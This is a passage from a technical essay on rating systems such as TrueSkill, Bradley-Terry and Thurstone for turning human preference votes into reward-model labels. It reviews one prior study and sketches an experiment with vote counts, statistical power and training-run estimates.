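At least one study has tried using TrueSkill to learn rewards. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) wanted reward functions that people could read, so they used a decision tree that divides an agent's possible situations and actions into groups and gives each group its own reward. They fitted these rewards to people's choices between pairs of recordings of the agent's behaviour.

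Bewley and Lecue treated each recording as a team and each group as a player. They used TrueSkill's feature for players who join only part of a game to weight each group's contribution by its share of the recording. With a fixed tree, this gave robust and plausible rewards. But the method also has to try many ways of splitting the tree, and each trial meant rerunning TrueSkill from the start, which took seconds, so they abandoned TrueSkill.

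They also tried Bradley-Terry for scoring whole recordings. A single wrong label often changed the ranking dramatically. Most recordings scored close to zero, while a few scored at least thousands of times higher. They switched to a least-squares fit of the Thurstone model, which uses the normal curve, and found it much less sensitive to wrong labels.

Something other than the choice of curve may have caused the extreme values. Bewley and Lecue's least-squares method never treats a preference as completely certain, which limits the effect of any one label. A Bradley-Terry fit without a prior has no such limit, so one mistaken loss can bring an undefeated recording's score down from infinity. The extreme values would also make sense if they used the strengths p instead of their logarithms. They describe these trials in an appendix without figures, so it is unclear how much a prior would have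 helped.

### The missing experiment

Testing how rating systems affect reward models would require several responses per prompt and human votes on many of the pairs. *HelpSteer2-Preference* is unsuitable because it has only two responses per prompt, so a rating system could combine only the votes on that one pair. One suitable design would have 1,000 prompts, six responses to each, and three annotators voting on each of the 15 pairs, for a total of 45,000 votes. The dataset would also need to record when each vote was cast and by whom.

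The researchers would then make labels from the same votes with Elo, Bradley-Terry, Glicko and TrueSkill, using the same rule for ties and the same recipe for turning ratings into labels. They could repeat the test after deleting some comparisons, to see whether uneven data increases the differences. Three further sets of labels would help to interpret the results:

- Labels from Elo with the votes in a different order would show how much of any difference comes from order alone.
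- Bradley-Terry labels with the same number of random reversals would show whether it matters which labels change.
- The original votes, used directly as labels, would show whether computing ratings helps at all.

Counting the labels that differ between rating systems takes almost no work and can be done before any training. If very few differ, there is little reason to train reward models on each set.

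A reward model's overall accuracy score could easily miss the effect of changing the rating system. Suppose the change reverses 4% of labels, and people split 55 to 45 on those pairs. A reward model that follows the wrong order on all of them would lose only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy on similar data. Collecting new votes on the reversed pairs alone would be more efficient. If the votes were independent, about 800 would be enough to distinguish a 55% preference from an even split with 80% power.

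The final language models would be the most expensive to compare. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of about one point, as they did for Liu and colleagues, detecting a one-point difference between two rating systems would take about 16 training runs per system, and a half-point difference would take about 63. People should also judge at least some of the final answers, because a model trained on human preferences could improve in ways that a language-model judge's scores don't reflect.
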